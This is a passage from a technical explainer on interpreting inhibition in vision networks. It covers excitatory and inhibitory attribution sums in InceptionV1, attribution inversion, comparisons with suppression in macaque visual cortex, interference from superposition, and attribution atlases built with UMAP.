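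The pre-activation reveals how close it came, but a value just below zero can still arise in two ways. A picture of a clear sky might have an E+ of 5 and an E− of 15, while a picture full of curved shapes might have 500 and 510. Both differences are −10. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the unit's bias.)

A scatter plot separates these cases. Each image is a point, with E− on the horizontal axis and E+ on the vertical axis. Images with equal differences lie on a diagonal line, and ranking by activation treats all the images on one diagonal as the same. The plot spreads them out:

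- maximally exciting images lie at the upper left, with high E+ and low E−
- maximally inhibiting images lie at the lower right
- irrelevant images, such as the sky, lie near the origin
- tense images lie at the upper right.

The unit responds to images above a diagonal whose position depends on the bias. With no bias, this diagonal is the line E+ = E−. A tense image can be on either side, because strong inhibition can reduce a response without eliminating it.

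Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1's earlier curve detectors excite later ones with a similar orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. An image that contains curves in both orientations should therefore produce large excitatory and inhibitory sums in a later detector, so the tense images may contain both.

### Where the opposing evidence is

Hamblin and colleagues' separate heatmaps of positive and negative scores show where in the image the evidence comes from, which E+ and E− do not, because they are totals over the whole source layer. For the curve detector, these maps distinguish two kinds of tense image.

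Some images contain exciting and inhibiting evidence in different places. In an S-shaped line, for example, one half bends the way the unit prefers and the other half bends the opposite way, so the positive map would be bright over one half and the negative map over the other. In other images, different channels provide opposing evidence at the same place. A patch of netting has lines at many orientations, so it could activate both exciting and inhibiting channels, and both maps would be bright at the same positions.

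The distinction affects how one may add up the scores. The previous section used a small block with two channels and two positions, in which the edge channel had scores of +3 on the left and −3 on the right, and the yellow channel had +1 and +2. The total is 3, but E+ and E− depend on what we add up first:

| Order of summing | Scores | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every score separate | +3, −3, +1, +2 | 6 | 3 |
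| Sum each channel over space first | 0, +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum each position over channels first | +4, −1 | 4 | 1 |

Summing attributions over space first can hide excitation at one position that is cancelled by inhibition at another. If channels are summed first, the same cancellation can happen within a single position. One should therefore separate positive and negative attributions before summing.

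The colour scale of the maps can also mislead. Most software gives the largest value in each heatmap the brightest colour, which makes weak evidence look as strong as decisive evidence. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) recommends setting the scale from the attributions of many images instead, so that a map can be bright everywhere or dark everywhere. For tense images, the positive and negative maps also need a common scale. Otherwise an E− of 2 could look as important as an E+ of 500.

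### Turning each half into an image

To show what the evidence is as well as where it is, Hamblin and colleagues use *attribution inversion*, which produces one synthetic image of the exciting evidence and another of the inhibiting evidence. It has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution vector for the feature's pre-activation.
2. Split it into a vector of the positive scores and a vector of the sizes of the negative scores. For the bill, these are (4, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6).
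3. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the source layer's response has the same pattern as the first vector.
4. Start again and do the same for the second vector.

If the method works, the first image should show something yellow and curved, and the second should show duck eyes. The second vector uses magnitudes because the source layer's activations come from ReLUs and can't be negative.

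The search needs a score for how well a candidate image matches. Let **t** be the vector to match and **z** the source layer's response to the candidate. The method maximises

(**z** · **t**) × cos(**z**, **t**)

The cosine similarity, cos(**z**, **t**), measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Neither factor would be enough alone, as three candidates for the bill's exciting half illustrate:

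| Candidate's response **z** | Dot product | Cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0, 0) | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| (4, 1, 0, 6), with duck eyes | 17 | 0.57 | 9.6 |
| (0.04, 0.01, 0, 0), almost blank | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

The first and second candidates have the same dot product, so using the dot product alone would allow the inhibiting evidence back into the image. The first and third have the same cosine, so using the cosine alone would allow an image that hardly activates the layer. The product of the two measures is highest for the first candidate.

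*Attribution accentuation* pursues the same goal but starts from the photograph instead of noise. It gives two altered versions of the picture, one with the exciting parts exaggerated and one with the inhibiting parts exaggerated, so a viewer can compare each with the original. The technique builds on *Feature Accentuation*, which exaggerates whatever raises a chosen feature in a given photograph x₀. In slightly simplified form, it maximises

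f_v(x) − λ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x₀)‖

The second term penalises moving the activations of some layer l away from those of the original. With λ at zero, the search drifts away from the photograph, and with a very large λ it barely changes the image. Early layers worked best for the penalty. Penalising changes in the pixels produced faint patterns all over the image, and using a very deep layer produced hallucinated objects. At each step, the method averages over 16 random crops with added noise, which favours patterns that survive small changes.

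Accentuating a feature can add things that were not in the original photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, even though "school bus" was among the categories the photograph inhibited most. They suggest using an attribution map as a mask, so that the changes show only in the regions that affected the feature.

Working from an attribution vector avoids part of this problem. A channel that is inactive in the photograph has an activation of zero, so its score is zero and it adds nothing to the vector being matched. But the search depends only on the vector's direction, so a photograph with an E+ of 0.01 could produce as vivid an image as one with an E+ of 500. For this reason, one should report the two sums alongside the pictures.

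#### Checking the synthetic images

Hamblin and colleagues checked whether the images they produced affect the target feature as intended. They used 1,000 tense images, 10 for each of 20 units in each of five layers. The images made from the positive scores excited the units, and the images made from the negative scores inhibited them.

For a source layer directly below the feature, a perfect match would guarantee this. If an image produced exactly (4, 1, 0, 0), the banana feature would return 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, and (0, 0, 0, 6) would give −24. The check is useful because the search may not find a close match, and even a perfect match guarantees nothing for layers further back. The check does not test whether a viewer would draw the right conclusion from the images.

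*Feature Accentuation* tested whether the network processes accentuated photographs as it processes natural ones, by correlating their activations in every layer. Ordinary feature visualisations correlated poorly with natural images of the same category. Accentuated photographs correlated better with natural images than the natural images did with each other.

They then tested whether accentuation helps people predict what activates a feature. Participants saw an image that strongly activates a feature but differs from its usual top images, and predicted which of two similar images would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the feature's top dataset images and 58.4% with an accentuated image. The researchers report a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021). However, guessing would give 50%, and each average has a standard error of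 about 5 percentage points, so the practical benefit may be small. This experiment tested only high activations.

### Suppression in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have recently found that the images a real neuron responds to least are often informative. Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from neurons in macaque V1, an early stage of visual processing, and V4, an intermediate one. They trained networks to predict each neuron's responses and used them to screen 1.2 million ImageNet images.

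Many of the neurons fired at a substantial rate even when the animal saw a grey screen, and images could raise or lower this baseline rate. The images predicted to suppress a neuron most strongly were about as similar to one another as the images predicted to excite it most strongly. Suppression was also specific, so a V4 neuron might be excited by one arrangement of contours and colours and suppressed by a different one.

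Other neurons were nearly silent at baseline, and the models could not identify the images that suppressed them. For each of these neurons, the rank of the test image with the lowest predicted response was close to random among the neuron's recorded responses. The models still predicted the strongest responses well.

A typical ReLU unit is more like the silent neurons. Neither a neuron's firing rate nor a ReLU's output can be negative, but a neuron that fires 20 times a second at rest can drop to 5, and the neurons downstream receive that lower rate. Unit mixed3b:379 has an average pre-activation of about −200, so for most images its output is already zero and cannot fall further. A ReLU unit with a bias of +20 could in principle behave like the neurons that fire at rest, because it would return 20 for a blank input and could signal suppression by returning less. Whether a unit can signal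 suppression this way therefore depends on its resting pre-activation as well as on the ReLU.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, compared the skewness of responses in V4 neurons and ResNet-50 units. Skewness is near 0 when responses extend about equally far in both directions and high when a few strong responses stand out from many weak ones. The median was 0.87 for V4 neurons. For ResNet-50 units after the ReLU, it was 0.99 in an early layer, 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one. They also showed a monkey images that their models predicted would suppress particular V4 neurons, and the neurons' responses fell below their rate during a blank screen.

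Their experiment with people agrees with Hamblin and colleagues' results. Participants guessed which of two images would produce the larger response. For models of V4 neurons, they did best after seeing both the most exciting and the most suppressing images. For ResNet-50 units, adding the suppressing images made little difference, and participants did worse when they saw only those.

Low-ranked images can still be useful for ReLU units. When Gondur and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the responses of ResNet-50 units, it learned more from a mixture of the highest- and lowest-ranked images than from the highest-ranked alone. Their explanation is that a model trained only on images of dogs may learn small differences between breeds without learning that the unit doesn't respond to cats and aeroplanes. For this purpose, the low-ranked images only need to be examples of what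 doesn't activate the unit, and don't have to share a pattern that a person could name.

Gondur and colleagues found little sign that the negative pre-activations of network units hold the same kind of information as the suppressed responses of neurons. A weighted sum of ResNet-50's activations predicted V4 responses better after the ReLU than before it, even though the ReLU discards information. The negative parts alone gave the worst predictions.

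Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe the suppressing images in words, using only neurons whose responses varied enough for the lowest ones to be informative. A language model wrote a description for each neuron, an image generator drew new pictures from it, and a model of the neuron predicted the response. In V4, the best picture brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile of responses to natural images for 97.6% of these neurons, compared with 13.3% for random pictures adjusted in the same way. In V1 the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%. InceptionV1 showed the opposite trend, with inhibiting images easiest to recognise in the first layer. However, the two tests measure different things, and Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too coarse to describe the exact orientations and spacings that V1 neurons respond to.

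These studies rely heavily on models of neurons. One reviewer of Franke and colleagues' study noted that only about half of the V4 neurons had a model accurate enough to use. The reviewer also said neuroscientists already knew that specific images can suppress neurons, and asked what the newly found suppressing features are. The recordings also cannot show whether a neuron's firing rate falls because inhibitory cells act on it or because it receives less excitation. In an artificial network, E+ and E− can distinguish these cases.

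### Suppression that E− leaves out

E− covers only what lowers the target feature's own pre-activation through the source layer. Networks can suppress a response in other ways, and the best known is competition between categories. The softmax computes the probability of category k from the logits z of all the categories:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the only two categories are "banana" and "lemon". If the banana logit is 5 and the lemon logit is 3, the probability of "banana" is 88%. If the lemon logit rises to 7, this probability falls to 12%, although the banana logit is still 5. The attribution vector for the banana logit may be the same in both cases, so E− would not reflect the change.

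One can explain the competition between the two logits by attributing their difference. With gradient × activation, the attribution vector of the difference is the difference of the two attribution vectors, so this requires no new method. A channel that adds 1 to "banana" and 4 to "lemon" gets a score of −3, so it makes "banana" less likely even though it excites the banana logit. The logits also have no ReLU after them, so how negative a logit is affects the softmax output. The objection to ranking images by their lowest values is therefore weaker for logits.

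Some networks also suppress responses by division. InceptionV1 has two steps near its input that divide each channel's value by an amount that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels. A simplified version is y = a / (1 + b), where a is the channel's value and b is its neighbours' activity. If a is 6 and b is 2, then y is 2. Gradient × activation gives a score of 2 to a and about −1.3 to b. The negative score correctly shows that b suppresses the response, but the scores add up to about 0.7 instead of 2, so E+ − E− no longer equals the response.

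Finally, the suppression may happen before the source layer. If duck eyes inhibit the yellow channel instead of the banana feature, the yellow channel returns 0 for the duck's bill. The banana feature's attribution vector then contains only the 1 from the curve channel and no inhibition. Moving the source layer further back would not help, because the yellow channel's ReLU is off and the gradient through it is zero. The units for warm colours and for eyes would both get a score of zero along this path. Finding the inhibition requires making the yellow channel's pre-activation the attribution target.

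## Attributions caused by interference between unrelated features

A maximally tense image appears to contain evidence both for and against the target feature, as the duck's bill does, but an image unrelated to the feature can also produce a large E+ and a large E−. If unrelated features share units, a picture of a dog may activate units that also serve the banana feature, and inhibition from elsewhere in the network then has to cancel this excitation. The attribution vector therefore has large positive and negative scores, although nothing in the picture resembles a banana.

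Hamblin and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They use two small networks to show that the same pattern of scores can come from either a shortage of units or the task itself.

### Absolute values with too few units

The first task comes from Elhage and colleagues. A network receives several numbers, each often zero, and has to return their absolute values. Two hidden units per number are enough to do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

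Hamblin and colleagues compared networks with six inputs and 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden units. With 12 units, each input can have its own pair. In a table of that network's attributions, with a row for each output and a column for each input, all the nonzero scores lie on the diagonal, so the third output depends only on the third input. With fewer units, nonzero scores also appear off the diagonal, and these grow as the number of units falls. The correct value of the third output never depends on the fifth input, so any nonzero score linking them is interference.

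Elhage and colleagues studied the weights of a network trained on this task and found a way in which it limits the damage. One hidden unit, A, serves two inputs with very unequal weights, for example A = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂). It adds ½A to the first output and 2A to the second. The second input then hardly disturbs the first output, but the first input strongly disturbs the second output. Another unit, B, therefore inhibits the second output when x₁ is positive. Suppose that B = ReLU(x₁) and that its weight on the second output is −5 (the numbers for B are invented). The second output then behaves as follows:

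| x₁ | x₂ | E+ (from A) | E− (from B) | Second output | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, x₂ is zero, so the input contains nothing relevant to the second output. Yet E+ is 4 and E− is 5, almost the same as the 5 and 6 of the duck's bill. It doesn't matter if B inhibits slightly too much here, because the ReLU turns negative values into zero. But when both inputs are active, as in the third row, the inhibition also removes the correct response.

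How often features interfere depends on how rare they are. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where only one of two features is active, from simultaneous interference, where both are active. If two independent features each appear in 1% of images, exactly one of them appears in about 2% of images, but both appear in only 0.01%. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of alternating interference, the kind that produces misleading tense images, if it can filter it out.

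A shortage of units does not always lead to sharing. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 100 inputs and 40 hidden units, where an exact solution would need 200 hidden units. When the inputs were almost always active (nonzero), each unit responded to a single input, so most inputs had no unit. Shared units appeared when about 10% of the inputs were active at a time, and at 0.1% every unit was shared among many inputs.

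### XOR, where the task requires inhibition

The second task is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network needs inhibition for this task even if it has plenty of units. If all its weights were positive or zero, raising an input could never lower the output. But XOR requires the output to fall from 1 to 0 when one input is already 1 and the other changes from 0 to 1.

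One solution uses two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and returns h₁ − 2h₂:

| a | b | E+ (from h₁) | E− (from h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Another solution, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), has no inhibition at the output, but each hidden unit receives equal excitation and inhibition when both inputs are 1.

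The inhibition in XOR is functional, meaning it helps compute the task's answer. The off-diagonal scores in the absolute-value network exist only because inputs share units, and they disappear when the network has enough units. E+ and E− alone are not enough to tell which of the two produced a tense image. In a toy network, adding units and retraining would show which it was. But in InceptionV1, nobody knows in advance how many units would be enough, and retraining would produce a different network.

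### The same images for many features

Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of interference in InceptionV1 by checking whether the same images have large attributions for many different features. Suppose there are F features and we select k images for each. The uniqueness of the selection is

U = (number of distinct images selected) / (F × k)

For example, choosing 10 images for each of 20 features gives 200 selections. U is 1 if all 200 selected images are different, and 10/200, or 0.05, if every feature has the same 10 images.

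They measured U for 20 units in each layer. When they selected the images that activated each unit most, U stayed close to 1 at every depth. When they selected images by the size of the attribution vector, U fell in the deeper layers, which means the same images had large attributions for many units.

The fall was smaller when size was measured by the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the scores' absolute values, so it equals E+ + E−. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which gives more weight to a few large ones. An attribution vector with 100 scores of 0.2 has an L1 norm of 20 and an L2 norm of 2. One with only two scores, +6 and −6, has an L1 norm of 12 and an L2 norm of about 8.5. The first vector is therefore larger by the L1 norm but smaller by the L2 norm. If interference consists of many small scores, the L2 norm should be less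 sensitive to it, so it is the better choice for finding images that matter to a particular feature.

Hamblin and colleagues interpret the fall in U as a sign of superposition, but the repeated images may simply contain many features. A photograph of a busy market might show fruit, faces, awnings and bicycles, and so contain real evidence for and against dozens of features. The high U of the top-activating images counts somewhat against this explanation, because an image with strong evidence for many features might be expected to rank near the top for several of them. But top-activating images often show one large object, and in a crowded scene each object may be too small to put the image near the top for any feature.

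The L1 norm can also produce repeats in a simpler way. Upstream activations are never negative after a ReLU, so for a source layer directly below the target, the L1 norm is Σ|wᵢ|hᵢ, which ignores the signs of the weights. Consider two target features with weights of (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) on four upstream units:

| Upstream activations | Pre-activation of first target | Pre-activation of second target | L1 norm for both |
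|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The two targets respond most strongly to different images, but the L1 norm ranks the images in the same order for both, with the image that activates everything first. A low U therefore suggests that the target features have sizeable weights on many of the same upstream units. Superposition would cause this, but so would useful inhibition, for instance if every dog feature needed to suppress every car feature.

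In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) casts doubt on superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's deep layers and instead blames architectural flaws that made the later layers overflow. Improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, also rejects that paper's example of a car feature spread over dog units, because no later unit reads the combination. Measuring U in both networks would help test whether crowded photographs cause the repeats. If they do, U should be about as low in the improved network as in the original.

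In the absolute-value example, unit A raises two unrelated outputs whenever x₁ activates it. This kind of interference may also be rare in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared set of activations that a transformer's layers read from and add to.

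### Whether separating the features solves the problem

If interference arises because features share units, one could try to separate the features before computing attributions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions at a time, chosen from a larger set. If direction **d**ᵢ has strength fᵢ and the target's weights are **w**, then direction i contributes fᵢ(**w** · **d**ᵢ) to the target's pre-activation. The attribution vector has one score per direction instead of one per unit.

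Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers. One unit, mixed3b:359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened when training penalised activity more heavily. If one orientation excites a later unit and the other inhibits it, that unit would then receive two separate scores instead of one. Gorton did not test whether the features make inhibition easier to interpret.

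Separating the features would not be enough, however, because the weights between them can also contain interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this in small networks. One of them compresses its features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstructs them. It can place five features in a plane at intervals of 72 degrees, like the corners of a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, an active feature contributes cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each of its two neighbours and cos 144°, or about −0.81, to each of the other two. Attributions to these features would include both excitation and inhibition, even though we know all five features exactly and none is relevant to another.

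In a harder version of their model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah, Turner and Conerly found that useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so discarding small weights could remove useful ones. In their simpler model, training a second network from a different random start helped distinguish them, because the useful weights were positive in both networks while the interference weights were unrelated. They also tested whether each weight was useful by checking whether removing it raised the loss, the error that training minimises.

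In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss test to a trained one-layer transformer. They wrote out the direct connections between its tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output made the model more likely to predict "utions" next. But "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions worse.

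They also found a clear case of functional inhibition in a feature that activates on line breaks in repetitive blocks of computer code. Earlier tokens excite the feature about equally at line breaks and at other blank characters, such as spaces. But the other blank characters have strong negative weights, so the feature needs much more excitation to activate on them. These negative weights were among the most useful into the feature, and they have the same role as the duck-eye channel in the banana example.

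This test would take a lot of compute in vision networks. Turner and colleagues had enough compute to measure the effect on the loss for only a sample of the weights. Using a score that takes less compute, based on how much each weight changes the model's output, they removed 70% of the weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the training loss ended near 3.33). But among weights with moderate effects, the score did not separate useful ones from harmful ones.

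The loss test also has trouble with inhibition that cancels interference. In the absolute-value example, deleting B's connection to the second output changes that output from 0 to 4 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The loss rises, so the connection counts as useful, just as the inhibitory connection in XOR does. To distinguish the two cases, one has to remove the excitation and the inhibition together. Removing all of x₁'s influence on the second output would make all three rows of the absolute-value table correct, but removing both connections in XOR would make the output always 0.

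*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also argues against testing weights one at a time, because weights can interact. It ranks all the weights, keeps only the top k, and measures the loss for different values of k. On a toy model from Olah, Turner and Conerly, its best ranking reached a lower loss with some weights removed than with all of them kept. A different method was better at identifying the weights known to be important, so the choice of test affects which method looks best.

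Some overlap between features is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each one's activity helps recover the others. If boats usually appear with the sea, a sea feature that partly excites a boat feature provides evidence that a boat is present, even when the boat is hard to see. Although this connection is interference between overlapping directions, it is also functional, because removing it would raise the loss.

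## Comparing thousands of images on one map

A map of the attribution vectors of thousands of images can suggest groups that nobody expected. But its appearance also depends on how similarity is measured, which images are included and which settings the mapping program uses.

### Measuring how similar two vectors are

The two usual measures are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors, so it depends on both the size of the scores and their pattern, while cosine similarity depends only on the pattern. If every vector is rescaled to length 1, the two measures put pairs in the same order of closeness, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2cos.

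The banana feature shows how much the choice can matter. Its attribution vectors were (4, 2, 1, 0) for the yellow banana, (0, 3, 2, 0) for the green banana, (4, 1, 0, −6) for the duck's bill, and all zeros for the grey wall.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana, green banana | 4.24 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Yellow banana, duck's bill | 6.16 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
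| Green banana, duck's bill | 7.75 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| Green banana, grey wall | 3.61 | undefined | undefined |

The yellow banana has a higher cosine similarity to the duck's bill than to the green banana, although the feature responds to both bananas and not to the bill. The yellow channel contributes 4 for both the yellow banana and the bill, and this shared excitation accounts for 16 of the 18 in their dot product. The eye channel contributes −6 for the bill but 0 for the yellow banana, so it lowers the cosine only by making the bill's vector longer.

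The cosine has this weakness whenever the source layer lies directly below the target and follows a ReLU. Upstream activations are then never negative, so a unit's score never has the opposite sign to its weight. The product of a unit's scores in two images is therefore never negative, and neither is the cosine. The lowest possible cosine between an image that strongly excites the feature and one that strongly inhibits it is 0, the same as between two images that excite it through different units.

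Euclidean distance has a different weakness, which is that it puts the green banana closer to the wall than to the yellow banana. A faint yellow banana with a tenth of the usual scores would be 4.12 from the vivid one and only 0.46 from the wall, although its cosine with the vivid one is 1. Bağcı and colleagues remove this weakness by rescaling the vectors. Rescaling is fairly safe for them because they study cases in which the unit activates, which excludes images like the duck's bill. Hamblin and colleagues include such images and map the attribution vectors without rescaling them.

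One way to keep the advantage of the cosine without grouping the bill with the banana is to compare only images whose outcomes are on the same side of zero. Another is to compare excitation and inhibition separately. The positive scores of the yellow banana and the bill have a cosine of 0.95, while their inhibition is 0 and 6 respectively. This correctly describes two images that excite the feature in nearly the same way but differ in what suppresses it.

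A third way is to add the pre-activation to the vector as an extra entry. The yellow banana becomes (4, 2, 1, 0, 7), the green banana (0, 3, 2, 0, 5) and the bill (4, 1, 0, −6, −1). This raises the cosine between the bananas from 0.48 to 0.83 and lowers the cosine between the yellow banana and the bill from 0.54 to 0.18. However, the comparison now partly reflects the pre-activation, which it was meant to explain, and the weight given to the extra entry is arbitrary.

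### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

An attribution vector may have hundreds of scores, but a map has only two coordinates. The oldest solution, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the data onto the plane that preserves the most variation, though this may still be very little. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of mapping methods, reports that the PCA plane for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each described by 768 numbers, captured less than 7% of the variation.

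The most popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, give up on preserving all distances and try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. For each image i, t-SNE first converts the distances to all the other images into probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_k exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of images i and j, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The squared distances from the yellow banana are 18 to the green banana, 21 to the wall and 38 to the duck's bill. If 2σ² is 10, the probabilities are 53%, 39% and 7%. The user sets the *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program finds a σ for each point that gives this number. In the example, the perplexity is about 2.4.

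The program also calculates similarities between points on the map, using 1/(1 + d²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. Placing true neighbours far apart increases the measure of mismatch much more than misplacing images that were already far apart.

UMAP begins by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default. UMAP and t-SNE both act like systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until the map settles. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's clusters look tighter because its attraction is stronger. On the four datasets they tested, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and a related method that aims to preserve distances kept the overall distances best.

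### The activation atlas

The idea of turning such a map into pictures comes from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues' *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). An activation atlas describes a whole layer rather than a single feature. To make one, they ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each image. They used UMAP to arrange these million vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they synthesised an image, or icon, that produces a similar pattern of activations.

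In the atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, the icons in one corner look like animal heads. Below them are fur and legs, then bare ground, which gradually changes into beaches and open water. Text and people are on the other side. Each cell is also labelled with the category that its average activations support most, calculated using gradient × activation.

Carter and colleagues used their atlases to predict the network's mistakes. One icon that contributed to "great white shark" looked partly like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network chose the intended category about two times in five. They picked these examples by hand, and not every icon leads to a working patch, but the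 test shows that an atlas can suggest hypotheses that are confirmed when tested on photographs.

An activation atlas cannot show why a particular feature responds, because its layout also reflects parts of the pictures that don't affect the feature.

### The attribution atlas

Hamblin and colleagues adapted the method to a single feature by mapping attribution vectors instead of activations. Their procedure has six steps:

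1. Compute the feature's attribution vector for each of 100,000 ImageNet training images.
2. Keep the 10,000 images whose vectors have the largest L2 norm. This leaves out images that neither excite nor inhibit the feature.
3. Arrange the 10,000 vectors on a plane with UMAP, and colour each point by the feature's activation for that image.
4. Place a grid over the plane and average the attribution vectors in each cell.
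5. Make an icon for each cell by attribution inversion, the optimisation described earlier. Here it uses the absolute values of the average scores, so that one icon can show both exciting and inhibiting evidence.
6. Run each icon through the network and colour its border by the activation it produces.

Hamblin and colleagues' main example is unit 9 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. The synthetic image that most inhibits this unit consists of low frequencies, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness or colour without fine detail. The lowest pre-activations are a poor guide to what the negative weights are for, so this image is weak evidence that the unit detects the absence of low frequencies. Hamblin and colleagues look at the tense regions of the atlas, where exciting and inhibiting evidence occur together. They conclude that the negative weights keep the unit's response moderate when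 an image contains low frequencies as well as the pattern the unit detects. This is a plausible interpretation of the atlas, but they did not test it by removing the low frequencies from those images or by deleting the negative weights.

Two of the steps can mislead. The average in step 4 may not resemble any of the images it came from. If a cell contained only the yellow banana and the duck's bill, the average would be (4, 1.5, 0.5, −3), and the icon would show a yellow curve with a faint duck's eye. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in this way, and they compare choosing it to choosing the bar width in a histogram.

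The border colour can have the wrong sign. Suppose an image has upstream activations of (2, 1, 0, 1) and an attribution vector of (4, 1, 0, −4), so its pre-activation is 1. Inversion searches for an icon with activations in the pattern (4, 1, 0, 4). If the match is perfect, the feature's pre-activation for the icon is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −7. The weights are applied twice, once in the attribution and once when the icon passes through the network, which exaggerates the effect of the channel with the largest weight. The border would mark the cell as inhibiting although its image activates the feature. Colouring the border by the average activation of the cell's photographs avoids this problem, and step 3 already provides these values.

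If the colours show that images with similar activations lie close together on the map, that also doesn't confirm that the map is right, because an image's activation is nearly the sum of the scores the program used to draw the map.

### Choosing which images to compare

The images chosen for comparison, or reference set, limit what a map can reveal. Ranking the banana feature's images in three ways gives three different sets:

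| Image | Pre-activation | L2 norm of attributions | Smaller of E+ and E− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 7 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Green banana | 5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Duck's bill | −1 | 7.3 | 5 |
| Flock of grey ducks | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by activation selects the bananas and leaves out the duck's bill. Ranking by the size of the attribution vector puts the flock first and the duck's bill second. With this ranking, the atlas for a feature that most images inhibit could be full of images that would not have activated it even without inhibition. The curve detector mixed3b:379, whose pre-activation is usually below zero, may be such a feature. Ranking by the smaller of E+ and E− selects images in which inhibition changed the output, but omits both bananas. Taking a fixed number of images from each ranking would cover all of these cases.

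Hamblin and colleagues found that selecting images by size gave more varied atlases when they measured size with the L2 norm rather than the L1 norm. This is in line with their finding that selecting by the L1 norm tends to pick the same images for many features.

Carter and colleagues also made atlases for single categories and tried two filters for selecting activation vectors. The stricter one keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen category more than any other. For "snorkel", this leaves ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. It removes fish, which are evidence for a snorkel but support other categories more strongly. The other filter selects vectors by the size of their contribution to the chosen category, and it keeps the fish.

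In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) also work category by category, looking for groups of images that a classifier recognises by an irrelevant clue. This suits an output category, because the images with its label are the ones it should respond to. For a feature inside the network, grouping images by label can hide the most interesting comparison, because a set labelled "banana" would never contain a duck.

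A convolutional feature has a value at every position in an image, so researchers must also choose where to measure it. For the curve detector, Hamblin and colleagues measured at the centre of each image, so a curve in the corner would not have counted. Carter and colleagues chose a random position in each image but avoided the edges. An atlas also covers only the kinds of images in the dataset. If a feature responds to X-rays for a separate reason, an atlas made from ordinary photographs will not show it.

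### How many images one can compare

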